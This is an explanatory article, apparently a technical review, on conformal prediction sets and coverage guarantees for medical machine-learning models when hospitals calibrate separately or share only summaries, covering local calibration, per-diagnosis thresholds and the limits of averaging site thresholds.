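# Uncertainty guarantees for medical and other safety-critical machine learning when the data cannot be pooled

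## Prediction sets, calibration and data that stay where they are

Machine-learning models analyse scans, classify blood cells and estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate. Most return a single answer, usually with a number that looks like a probability. A clinician acting on the answer wants to know how often such answers are right. Measuring this requires labelled cases, meaning past patients with confirmed diagnoses. A big teaching hospital may have thousands, but a small clinic has few, as does almost any hospital faced with a rare disease. The other cases are held by institutions that may not share them.

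Kumar, Alam and Chakraborty (2026) claim in *TrustFed* that strong guarantees about uncertainty require neither centralized access to data nor overly conservative predictions. A model can always include the right diagnosis by listing every possible disease, but such a list is useless to a doctor. Their method, also called TrustFed, sets the level of caution for each patient from the hospitals whose cases look most similar. Whether the claim holds depends a good deal on what counts as a strong guarantee and on what the hospitals still send one another.

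The guarantees come from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed from the late 1990s. It replaces a model's single answer with a *prediction set*, which is a list of labels for a diagnosis or an interval for a quantity such as blood pressure. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the set to a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that remains once a doctor has ruled out the unlikely ones. A longer list means more uncertainty. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. The user chooses a target coverage of 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90%. *Set size* is the number of labels in the set, or the width of the interval. If two methods have equal coverage, the one with smaller sets is more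 useful.

### From scores to sets

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which needs only one round of training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, give the general procedure. For a diagnosis it comes to this:

1. Train a model on one batch of labelled cases, then freeze it.
2. Choose a *score*, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's output. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to that diagnosis.
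3. Take n further labelled cases that the model has never seen, the *calibration cases*. Compute the score of each one's true diagnosis and sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The *threshold* is the score at rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new patient, compute the score of every candidate diagnosis and keep those that do not exceed the threshold.

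Take a single hospital with 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1. The rank is ⌈0.9 × 100⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Suppose that this score happens to be 0.82. A patient arrives short of breath, and the model spreads its probability over four candidate diagnoses:

| Candidate diagnosis | Model's probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.52 | 0.48 | yes |
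| Heart failure | 0.28 | 0.72 | yes |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.13 | 0.87 | no |
| Asthma | 0.07 | 0.93 | no |

A threshold of 0.82 includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.18, so the set is pneumonia and heart failure. The hospital's 90% coverage figure comes from the 99 past cases, not from the model's own probabilities for the two diagnoses, which add up to 80%. It applies to the procedure over many patients rather than to this patient. The set excludes pulmonary embolism, which has a probability of 13%. A physician may well dislike that, since a missed embolism can kill, but coverage gives every miss the same weight.

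A better model would give the true diagnoses higher probabilities, which would lower the threshold. If the 90th score were 0.30, a diagnosis would need a probability of 0.70 to be included. This patient's set would be empty, which counts as a miss.

For a numerical outcome, the usual score is the distance between the true value and the predicted one, and the set is the prediction plus or minus the threshold. Every patient then gets an interval of the same width, which is unsuitable if some patients are much harder to predict than others. Dividing the distance by an estimate of each patient's variability gives wider intervals to the harder cases.

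The average coverage guarantee holds for any choice of score, but that choice greatly affects how useful the prediction sets are. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) takes the extreme case of scores that are pure random noise. The sets then have valid coverage but are worthless, because they are random selections of labels, just large enough to reach the target. With four diagnoses and a 90% target, each diagnosis is included about nine times in ten, so the average set holds about 3.6 of the four.

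### Why the sets reach their target

The proof uses the rank of the new patient's score among all the scores. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new patient's true diagnosis, which is still unknown. Let k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, and assume that k ≤ n. By step 4, the set contains the true diagnosis exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the kth smallest calibration score. Assume for now that no two scores are equal. Then the set contains the true diagnosis exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, which means that Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores.

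Now suppose that the n + 1 cases are *exchangeable*, which means that their order carries no information: any reshuffling of them was as likely as the order in which they actually came. The new score is then equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places. So

P(the set contains the true diagnosis) = k / (n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

For the hospital above, that is exactly 90/100. Ties can raise coverage but not lower it. If we break them at random, the new score still has the same chance of ranking among the first k, and whenever it does, it cannot exceed the threshold.

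The rank includes the "+ 1" because the new patient's score is ranked along with the calibration scores. If a hospital with 100 calibration cases used the 90th smallest score, its coverage would be 90/101, slightly more than 89%, so the formula uses the 91st instead. With only eight cases, the formula gives a rank of nine, but there is no ninth score. The convention is then to set the threshold to infinity, which admits every diagnosis. At a 90% target, a hospital therefore needs at least nine calibration cases before it can rule anything out.

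The same calculation shows that, without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), or one percentage point with 99 cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this bounds coverage, not set size. A poor model still produces large sets, because large sets are needed to make up for its errors.

The argument uses exchangeability only once, to go from "sorted together" to "equally likely to land in any place". It holds even with an inaccurate model, a distribution that is not bell-shaped or a small n, as long as the new patient is, statistically, one more draw from the same pool as the calibration cases. Random draws from one stable patient population meet that condition. A hospital that calibrates on last year's patients and then replaces its scanner may not meet it. A hospital that calibrates on its training cases does not meet it, because the model fits those cases too closely.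 Their scores come out too low, and new patients' scores tend to land above the threshold, which is why step 3 uses fresh cases.

Coverage can fall far below the target when the condition is broken. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets with a target of 95%. When the test points came at random from the same source as the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of them on every dataset. The harder tests used conditions that the training data did not represent, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training set, or engines with a new kind of fault. Mean coverage then fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval, including ordinary conformal methods. The twelfth, a conformal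 method that reweights its calibration cases, gave no finite interval for 85% of the points on average. The datasets are not medical, but the same rank argument applies to patients and fails when the same condition is broken.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an *average guarantee*, taken over both new patients and the draw of the calibration cases. A batch of 99 may by chance contain too many easy patients, which sets the threshold too low for all later patients. A stronger, high-probability guarantee limits that risk. The average also combines easy and hard patients, and Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score in the example tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often.

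A hospital with a stable patient population and a modest number of its own labelled cases can get an average coverage guarantee without central data, and its coverage will barely exceed the level it asked for. In this weak sense, the TrustFed claim was true before TrustFed. The claim only becomes interesting for a network whose hospitals differ, or for a guarantee stronger than an average one.

### Uncertainty estimates without this guarantee

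Hospitals can express a model's uncertainty in other ways, and some work well. But none of the methods below has a finite-sample coverage guarantee, meaning one that holds for the number of cases a hospital has and without assumptions about the distribution of its patient data.

The simplest approach is to treat the model's probabilities as correct. In most neural-network classifiers, they come from a softmax, a final step that turns raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. If these numbers were exactly right, a hospital could list diagnoses from most to least likely until their total probability passed 90%, with no need for calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates call this the ideal rule, but explain that it fails in practice because softmax outputs are a heuristic and may be badly overfit.

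Temperature scaling tries to correct a model's predicted probabilities by dividing its raw outputs by one fitted number before the softmax, which makes all the probabilities more extreme or less extreme together. Calibration here means that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* fitted the number on 2,565 images, and the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, fell from 2.3% to 0.8% on the internal test images. The paper still set aside another 1,282 images for a conformal threshold.

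For yes-or-no outcomes, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a limit on every recalibration method that keeps different outputs different, as temperature scaling does. If the model's outputs vary continuously, no such method can guarantee, for every possible distribution, a calibration error below the irreducible randomness of the outcome, however much data it uses. Intuitively, if no two patients ever get the same probability, there is never a group with a predicted risk of, say, 23.71% in which to count outcomes. Sorting the outputs into K bins and reporting the observed frequency in each bin guarantees an expected calibration error of at most √(K/2n), which is about 7% for ten bins and 1,000 cases. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) makes the same distinction between scaling and binning, and recommends some form of binning as the last step. Even with binning, a reliable probability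 for one yes-or-no outcome is not the same as a prediction set, which is a list of diagnoses that contains the right one 90% of the time.

Other methods estimate uncertainty from how much several predictions for the same case disagree. An ensemble gets these predictions from several networks that start training from different random values. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, each time with a random part of it switched off. These estimates often rank cases in roughly the right order but get the scale wrong, as *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* shows. In its 68 test cases, 95% intervals from Monte Carlo dropout contained the true tumour volume only 66% or 72% of the time, depending on the dropout rate. The width of these intervals still correlated with segmentation error at 0.79 and 0.81, about the same as for the study's two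 ensembles (0.78 and 0.82). The ensembles, which used evidential deep learning, produced intervals that contained the true volume in 87% and 93% of cases. With so few cases, the gap between 93% and the 95% target could be due to chance. Finding out which of the four models came close to the target required a labelled test set.

These methods complement conformal prediction. An ensemble that ranks cases well provides a good score, which keeps the prediction sets small, and the conformal step then calibrates the score's scale. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* assigns the same roles in eye disease, with Monte Carlo dropout and related methods giving strong estimates of variance and conformal prediction adding the finite-sample guarantee they lack.

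Bayesian methods are the most natural alternative when the data are held in many places. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a distribution over its possible parameters, and updates it with data to get a posterior. Federated versions let each hospital contribute to a common posterior without handing over records. According to *Federated Generalised Variational Inference* (2025), they aim for the posterior that pooled data would give, which is itself a flawed target if the model's assumptions are wrong. Zhang, Zecchin and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Martingale Posterior Sampling*, also warn that a badly chosen prior can severely damage both accuracy and calibration. Their method does without the usual prior and had the lowest mean calibration error among the federated methods they tested that need only one round of communication. This is a good experimental result, but it does not guarantee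 calibration for patients at a new hospital.

The word "certified" in this literature can mislead. In *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport*, Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the posterior probability that a model drawn at random from a federated Bayesian posterior has a safety property, for instance that no small change to an image's pixels alters the predicted class. On two standard sets of small test images, their bounds for the combined model ranged from 22.51% to 46.89%. These are bounds on a probability over models, so they do not give a bound on coverage, which is a probability over patients.

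### Federated learning, and what it leaves open

Kumar and colleagues note that HIPAA in the United States, the GDPR in Europe and India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act limit the centralization and cross-border sharing of patient data, and they link these laws to patients' trust. Lu and colleagues write that financial incentives also hinder hospitals from pooling records.

Federated learning is the usual response. It trains one model across several *sites* (data holders, usually hospitals) by moving the model instead of the records. A central server sends the current model to every site. Each site trains it for a while on its own patients and sends back the changed parameters. The server then averages the returned parameters, weighting each site by its number of training cases, and the next round begins. If site j has nⱼ of the n training cases in the network and returns parameters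 wⱼ, the new model's parameters are the sum of (nⱼ/n)wⱼ over all sites. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a specialist centre has the patients with a rare disease, large hospitals have the general population, and together they can train a screening model that neither could train alone. *Federated Conditional Conformal Prediction via Generative Models* (2025) says the approach is most valuable in fields where governance or law rules out a central database.

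All of this concerns training, which produces a model but no threshold. "The data stay where they are" can refer to several kinds of data, and the training records matter least for coverage. The rank argument requires only that they be separate from the calibration cases. A network could therefore train a model by federated learning, train one on a public archive or buy a finished one, and a proper threshold would bring coverage to the target in each case. A worse model would produce larger prediction sets.

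The threshold, however, comes from the calibration records. Wen, Simeone and Xing (2026) point out in *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* that in healthcare these records, like the training data, are often spread over sites, each with its own mix of patients. If a network trained its model by federated learning but then collected labelled cases in one place for calibration, it would give up the protection that federated training had provided.

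Hospitals can calibrate together without sharing scans or charts, because the threshold depends on the calibration records only through their scores. Each site can compute its own scores and send them to a server, which sorts them together and gets exactly the threshold that the full records would have given. The scores are still information about patients, though. Lu and colleagues worry that sharing them could compromise privacy, so in their method each site sends a compressed sketch of its scores. Kumar and colleagues, who have the same concern, have each site send only its own threshold and a measure of how near each new patient lies to its calibration cases. How the law treats such summaries is a separate question. "Without central data" can therefore describe methods that share anything from a full list of scores to one threshold per site.

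The harder obstacle is statistical, and neither encryption nor compression removes it. If ten hospitals see similar patients, a new patient at any of them is another draw from the same population, and the rank argument still holds. But if one of the ten takes the difficult referrals, its patients' scores concentrate in the top ranks, and a threshold that covers 90% of patients across the network covers a smaller share of that hospital's patients. The hospitals with easier cases get more than 90% coverage, but their lists are longer than they need to be.

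## Choosing the guarantee, and what one site can get alone

A network of hospitals can meet a 90% coverage target exactly while one hospital falls far short of it. Suppose a large hospital treats 80% of the network's patients, a small one treats the other 20%, and both use the same threshold. If the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 96% of patients at the large hospital and 66% at the small one, coverage over the whole network is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 66% = 90%. About one patient in three at the small hospital gets a set without the right diagnosis, compared with one in 25 at the large one.

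The gap could be even wider. A 90% target allows misses for 10% of the network's patients, wherever they are. If all the misses were at the small hospital, half of its patients would get a wrong list. A hospital with only 10% of the network's patients could have no coverage at all while the network still averaged 90%.

### Whose coverage, and how certain

A promise of 90% coverage is incomplete until the network specifies which patients it refers to. The easiest population to cover is the *network mixture*, formed by picking a site with fixed probabilities (80% and 20% in the example) and then drawing a patient from that site. A network can also aim for 90% at each site, at a site that has not joined yet, within each patient group or diagnosis, or for each individual patient.

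The hospital must also decide how much protection it needs against an unrepresentative draw of calibration cases. In *Marginal and training-conditional guarantees in one-shot federated conformal prediction*, Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues (2024) express the options in terms of A, the miss rate that results from the calibration cases a hospital happened to draw. A varies from one batch of cases to another. The average guarantee limits only its mean over all such batches, E[A] ≤ α. The *high-probability guarantee* requires P(A ≤ α) ≥ 1 − β. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the hospital can be 95% confident that the threshold it uses covers at least 90% of its future patients.

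| Coverage for | Average form | High-probability form | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network mixture | 90% of the network's patients, averaged over batches of calibration cases | 95% confidence that the threshold in use covers 90% of the network's patients | Calibration cases that represent the mixture |
| Each site | 90% at every site, averaged over batches | 95% confidence of 90% coverage at any given site | Labelled cases from every site |
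| A site not yet seen | 90% for one patient at a new site, averaged over possible new sites | 95% probability that the sets cover at least 90% of a new site's patients | New sites that are like further draws from the same pool of sites |
| A patient group or diagnosis | 90% within each, averaged over batches | 95% confidence of 90% coverage within any given one | Enough labelled cases of each |
| Each individual patient | 90% for every exact patient profile, averaged over batches | 95% confidence of 90% coverage for every profile | Assumptions about the distribution; impossible without them |

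The two forms of guarantee for an unseen site follow definitions in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). In both, the probability is taken over the draw of the new site as well as the old ones.

Coverage at each site is a stronger guarantee than coverage of the mixture. Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026), in *Multi-source conformal prediction*, point out that coverage of at least 1 − α within every group gives at least 1 − α for any mixture of the groups. If both hospitals in the example had 90% coverage, the network's coverage would stay at 90% even if the small hospital doubled its share of patients. Under the single threshold, which gives 96% coverage at the large hospital and 66% at the small one, the same change would lower the network's coverage to 84%. The mixture's coverage is of little use to a hospital deciding whether to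 rely on the sets unless it knows that its patients resemble those at the other sites.

### What no method can promise

Patients would like the guarantee to apply to them individually. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who tells patients how much a drug should lower their blood pressure, giving each a range with 95% coverage. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall yet never for patients under 25, as long as they are right for more than 95% of older patients. Coverage for each individual patient would rule this out, because the range would have to be right for at least 95% of patients with exactly the same age, history, symptoms and test results. This would have to hold for practically every such profile and for every possible distribution of the data.

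*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that no informative method can do this when exact profiles do not recur. For a numerical outcome, the intervals must be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. For a diagnosis, each possible label, however implausible, must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With four candidate diagnoses and a 90% target, the set then holds at least 3.6 of them on average, which is no better than using random scores.

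The proof compares two worlds that the hospital cannot tell apart. Suppose that a method keeps the promise under every distribution, yet for some group of profiles it lists pulmonary embolism with a probability of only 70%. We can shrink this group until it makes up one patient in a million, so a hospital with 1,000 records has about a 0.1% chance of holding even one record from it. The second world is identical except that everyone in the group has an embolism. Apart from that 0.1% chance, the hospital's records look the same in both worlds, so the method still lists embolism for about 70% of these patients. Their coverage is therefore about 70%, below the promised 90%. The same argument works for any diagnosis, so the method must list each one at least 90% of the time. For a numerical outcome, the group's outcomes in the second world are spread over a range so wide that any finite interval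 misses most of them.

The argument depends on shrinking the group, which is possible only if no single profile has a positive probability of its own. A profile that consists of sex and a ten-year age band recurs, so a hospital can calibrate on earlier patients who share it. A CT scan or a full panel of laboratory values practically never recurs. Vovk also notes that the bound cannot be improved, because a method that randomly lists everything 90% of the time and nothing the other 10% satisfies the requirement.

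Assumptions about the data can make coverage for every patient profile possible. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the impossibility from classical testing theory and contrasts it with the textbook linear model, in which the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus bell-shaped noise of constant spread. If that model is true, the standard prediction interval has exactly the stated coverage for every profile. Lei and Wasserman assume much less, essentially that the distribution is smooth, and get coverage that approaches the target for every profile as the number of cases grows. Neither result gives a hospital much assurance about an unusual patient, because the two worlds in the proof produce the same records, so the hospital cannot check from its records whether the assumption holds for that patient.

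A natural compromise is to guarantee coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least, say, 10% of patients, rather than for every single profile, without naming the subgroups in advance. Barber and colleagues show that this is possible but requires wider prediction sets. If the sets miss at most 1% of all patients, a subgroup of 10% has a miss rate of at most 10%, even if every miss falls within it. So 99% coverage on average gives at least 90% in every such subgroup. In general, average coverage of 1 − αδ guarantees coverage of 1 − α in every subgroup of share at least δ. They also prove that, when the features are continuous, no method can give this guarantee with intervals essentially shorter than those from this crude approach.

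A site can do better for groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25, because it can collect cases from each group and calibrate on them separately. Methods also exist for groups that overlap. A patient might find it most natural to ask for coverage among similar patients, meaning those within some distance in the space of features. Barber and colleagues construct a method for this guarantee, and its intervals can be nearly as short as possible if there are many more cases than features. They also show that if the number of features is at least 2n + 1, where n is the number of cases, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee requires intervals as wide as covering every subgroup would. An image has thousands of features, so a site that wants coverage among similar patients has to reduce the image to a few numbers first or accept an approximate guarantee.

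#### Other populations and other hospitals

Hore and colleagues note that informative sets also cannot generally guarantee coverage under every possible test population without assumptions about the source and test populations, even with one source of data. This is because a population could consist entirely of patients with whichever diagnosis the method leaves out. Under covariate shift, hospitals differ only in the patients they see, and the same features imply the same outcome probabilities everywhere. Even then, a population could consist almost wholly of patients with one rare profile, so covering all populations amounts to covering all profiles.

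Duchi and colleagues prove the analogous result for sites. They treat hospitals as draws from a pool so large that the next hospital is practically never one already in the data. Suppose a method guarantees, for almost every hospital in the pool and whatever the hospitals' data look like, a 95% probability of covering at least 90% of the patients there. Suppose also that all patients at the same hospital get intervals of equal width, which simplifies the proof. Then at almost every hospital the intervals are infinite with probability at least 95%. The proof is like the one for patients, but uses a rare kind of hospital instead of a rare profile.

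This result affects a vendor who wants to promise 90% coverage at whichever hospital buys the model next. The vendor can offer coverage averaged over hospitals of the same kind, but to promise it to each buyer, the vendor needs labelled cases from that buyer or an assumption about how its patients differ. A fixed network of ten hospitals that all have labelled cases is not affected, because the method can use data from each of them.

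### Calibrating on a site's own cases

The small hospital with 66% coverage can fix it without asking anyone for data. It keeps the shared model and applies the split conformal procedure to its own held-out labelled cases to get a new threshold. If the large hospital does the same, both have an average guarantee of 90%. The small hospital's lists get longer, because its threshold was too low, and the large hospital's lists get shorter.

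Local calibration needs no communication after training, so it is the baseline for judging TrustFed or any other federated method. Such a method justifies its communication and privacy risks only if it offers something a hospital cannot get from its own cases.

The guarantee a hospital can get alone depends on how many calibration cases, n, it has. For coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is finite only if (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1. An average guarantee therefore needs at least 9 cases at 90% coverage, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

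Nine calibration cases are enough for the theorem, but a site's actual coverage can still vary widely by chance. Each calibration score can be replaced by the share of the site's future patients whose scores are no higher. If scores never tie, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the share for the threshold is the site's coverage. Coverage is therefore the rth smallest of n uniform random numbers, where n is the number of calibration cases and r is the rank of the threshold, so it follows a Beta(r, n − r + 1) distribution. Its mean is p = r/(n + 1), which matches the average guarantee, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/(n + 2)). Humbert and colleagues add that ties can only raise coverage.

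For a hospital with 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The average guarantee therefore leaves about a 46% chance that the hospital's real coverage is below 90%. Any shortfall will probably be small, since the chance of coverage below 85% is only 6%. With nine cases, the chance of coverage below 80% is 13%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases as a rule of thumb, because coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

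A hospital that wants the high-probability guarantee raises r until the Beta distribution has no more than 5% of its weight below 90% coverage. The highest rank available is n, which makes the largest calibration score the threshold. This threshold is too low only if all n scores come from the 90% of patients with the lowest scores, which has a probability of 0.9ⁿ. That probability is 5.2% for 28 cases and 4.7% for 29, so the hospital needs at least 29 cases. At the same 95% confidence, the minimum is 59 cases for 95% coverage and 299 for 99% coverage.

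The calculation is a special case of a binomial rule by Vovk. He also gives a simpler formula, which lowers the permitted miss rate α by √(ln(1/β)/2n) before calibrating. The simpler formula requires well over 150 cases for 90% coverage at 95% confidence, so a small hospital should use the exact binomial rule.

The table below shows what a hospital can get from different numbers of cases at a 90% target when scores are distinct. The last column gives the average coverage for a hospital that requires 95% confidence. Coverage above 90% in that column is extra caution, which makes the sets larger.

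| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Average coverage with 95% confidence of reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 23% | not available |
| 29 | 5.4 points | 17% | 96.7% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 6% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | under 0.01% | 91.5% |

With 99 cases, the hospital has to use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. How much this lengthens its lists depends on the model. If the highest scores are close together, the two thresholds are too, and the lists grow very little. If a few patients have very poor predictions, the new threshold may be high enough to add several diagnoses to every patient's list.

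The confidence level also applies to one hospital at a time. If ten hospitals calibrate separately, each with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one falls short may be as high as 40%. For 95% confidence in all ten together, each hospital would need at least 51 cases.

A hospital that trains its own model has fewer cases left for calibration, because cases used for training cannot also be used to calibrate. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe full conformal prediction, which avoids this problem by using every case for both purposes. It adds the new patient to the data with a provisional diagnosis, retrains the model, and repeats this for each possible diagnosis. This is rarely practical with a large neural network, and the high-probability guarantee does not hold in general for full conformal prediction. Using a model trained elsewhere is simpler, since the hospital can then use all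 of its labelled cases for calibration.

### Coverage for each diagnosis

A hospital with 90% coverage overall may still miss most cases of one disease. In the previous section's example, the model gave the patient short of breath a 13% probability of pulmonary embolism, and the threshold excluded that diagnosis. If the model tends to give low probabilities of embolism to patients who have one, the threshold will exclude the correct diagnosis for many of them, but overall coverage can still be 90% because other diagnoses are more common.

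The remedy is to calibrate each diagnosis separately. The hospital sorts its calibration cases by confirmed diagnosis and computes one threshold per diagnosis. When a new patient arrives, it compares the patient's score for each candidate diagnosis with the threshold for that diagnosis. It does not need to know the diagnosis beforehand, because it tests each candidate against past patients who really had that condition. For example, if the threshold from past embolism patients is 0.90 and the new patient's score for embolism is 0.87, embolism is now on the list. Vovk proves that this procedure gives an average guarantee within each diagnosis, and the high-probability guarantee also holds within each diagnosis.

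Vovk's spam-filtering experiment shows the effect, and its two labels make it a reasonable proxy for a yes-or-no diagnosis. The filter had 999 calibration messages and a permitted error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits of the data, ordinary calibration gave an error rate of 5.8% overall, but 3.6% for legitimate email and 9.1% for spam. Calibrating the two classes separately gave rates of 5.1% and 5.2%, and raised the share of messages that received both labels from 0.4% to 1.2%. This increase was small because the classifier was already accurate. A weaker model would have to give both labels far more often.

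Separate calibration also lets a hospital set a different target for each disease. Vovk suggests this for spam filtering, where losing a real email does more harm than letting an advertisement through. A hospital could aim for 99% coverage of embolisms and 90% of asthma attacks if it has at least 99 past embolism patients to calibrate on.

The guarantee also holds when the mix of diseases changes, as long as each condition continues to look the same. Every diagnosis then keeps its own coverage, and so does any mix of them. A winter with twice as many pneumonias would not break this guarantee, but it could easily break one based on a single threshold. The guarantee also holds across hospitals that differ only in how common each condition is (label shift).

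But the minimum sample sizes now apply to each diagnosis. For 90% coverage, the hospital needs 9 confirmed cases of every condition for the average guarantee and 29 for the high-probability one. If one in 200 labelled patients has a given disease, the hospital must label about 1,800 patients to find 9 cases and about 5,800 to find 29. Vovk advises having at least about 100 cases in a typical category, which for this disease would mean labelling about 20,000 patients.

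When a disease has fewer than nine cases, its threshold is infinite and it appears on every patient's list. One such entry might be tolerable as a reminder, but a dermatology clinic with 20 conditions this rare would give every patient a list of at least 20, which no doctor would read. The clinic could merge the rare conditions into one category and calibrate them together, but the 90% would then hold only on average across the category, and the model might still miss one of the conditions every time.

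Coverage for each patient group likewise requires enough calibration cases in every group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a medical classifier that should have correct coverage in every racial and ethnic group, so a hospital calibrates it within each group. Here the hospital knows the group when the patient arrives and only needs to look up that group's threshold. If it wants coverage for each of ten diagnoses within each of eight combinations of sex and age, it has 80 categories and needs at least 720 cases, even if they are spread evenly.

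### What other sites can add

More calibration cases make coverage less variable. If ten hospitals see similar patients and have 99 calibration cases each, using all 990 cases reduces the standard deviation of coverage from 3 percentage points to 1. A hospital that requires 95% confidence can then aim for average coverage of about 91.5% instead of 95%, which also makes its prediction sets smaller.

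Sets also get smaller when the model improves. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, among all methods with valid coverage for exchangeable data, the most efficient sets come from a conformal method whose score is the inverse of the true conditional density of the outcome given the features. For a diagnosis, this density is the probability that a patient with these features has the condition. No hospital knows these probabilities, but a model trained on many hospitals' patients may estimate them better than one trained on a single hospital's. A hospital can get this gain through federated training and still calibrate alone.

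A hospital most needs help with calibration for rare diagnoses. If ten hospitals each have three cases of a disease, each hospital's threshold for it is infinite. Together they have 30 cases, which is enough even for the high-probability guarantee, provided the disease looks much the same at all ten. A hospital that has just installed the model and has no labelled cases yet depends on other hospitals to calibrate it for every diagnosis.

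A teaching hospital with 5,000 calibration cases has much less to gain. The standard deviation of its coverage is already only 0.4 percentage points, and it can reach the high-probability target with hardly any extra caution. If it adopts a common threshold and the other hospitals' patients are easier or harder to diagnose than its own, its coverage may end up further from 90% than its own sampling error would have put it.

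## Calibrating together when the sites' patients are alike

Suppose that five hospitals use the same model and have 20 calibration cases each. Suppose also that their patients are alike, meaning that every calibration case and every future patient is an independent draw from one population. If a server had all 100 scores, it would use the 91st smallest as the threshold for a 90% target, and average coverage would be 91/101, or 90.1%. The hospitals want a threshold about as good without sending it all their scores.

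### Why the pooled threshold is hard to get

A server can work out the mean of all the scores from each site's total and number of cases, but it cannot find the score at a given rank this way. The nine scores above the 91st smallest of the 100 can be spread over the hospitals in any way, so the 91st could be anything from its own hospital's 11th smallest score to its largest.

In *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction*, Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues (2023) reject the simple option of having the hospitals send all their scores, because of privacy and the amount of communication required. For a hospital network, only the privacy objection matters much, since a few thousand numbers are easy to send.

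The server could also search for the threshold. It proposes a value, each hospital replies with how many of its scores are below that value, and the server then raises or lowers the value. If scores lie between 0 and 1, ten rounds locate the threshold to within 0.001. But every round has to wait for the slowest hospital, and every reply discloses another count. The methods below need only one message from each site.

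### Averaging the sites' thresholds

In the simplest one-message method, each site computes its own threshold and the server averages them. Lu and Kalpathy-Cramer (2021) proposed this in *Distribution-Free Federated Learning with Conformal Predictions* and tested it on six medical image datasets, each split into four simulated hospitals. With a 90% target, the averaged threshold gave coverage between 90.5% and 97.7%. Compared with the first hospital's own threshold, it produced smaller prediction sets on the four larger datasets and slightly larger ones on the two small datasets. For blood cells, the mean size fell from 5.4 labels to 2.3.

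These results are weak evidence for averaging. The first hospital's own threshold covered 96.8% to 100% of cases on the four larger datasets, although split conformal prediction should barely exceed its target when scores are distinct. Something other than sampling error was inflating the local sets, which makes averaging look better by comparison. The other three hospitals also had 30% of their labels shuffled in the experiment, which should have raised their thresholds and made the averaged sets larger.

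The paper does not prove that the averaged threshold reaches the target coverage, and in general the threshold does not reach it. The rank argument does not apply to an average, because it uses only the order of the scores and an average depends on the distances between them. If 20 sites have one calibration case each, each site can only send that case's score. The server then averages 20 ordinary scores, although the threshold should be a high one. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, a formula by Humbert and colleagues gives coverage of 62%. Using the 19th smallest of the same 20 scores as the threshold would give 90.5%.

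Larger calibration sets do not always help. Suppose that 80% of patients are easy for the model and score 0.1, while the other 20% are hard and score 0.9. Fifty sites have 20 cases each. For a 90% target, each site sends its second-largest score as its threshold, and the thresholds are averaged. A site sends 0.1 if it has fewer than two hard patients among its 20, which has a chance of about 7%. One such site pulls the average below 0.9, and every hard patient then gets a prediction set without the right answer. The chance that all 50 sites send 0.9 is under 3%, so average coverage is 80.6%.

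In this example the sites could fix the average by sending their largest scores, but Humbert and colleagues prove that no such fix works in general. For any target, there are score distributions for which averaging falls below the target whichever ranks the sites use, even with arbitrarily many cases per site. This rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that averaging would fail with ten hospitals, because the proof needs the number of sites to grow extremely fast, for instance as nⁿ for n cases per site.

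Averaging can also be too cautious, because one site with a few extreme scores raises the threshold for every site. In the 2023 paper's simulation with outliers, which had 50 sites with 20 cases each, averaging gave visibly wider intervals than pooling.

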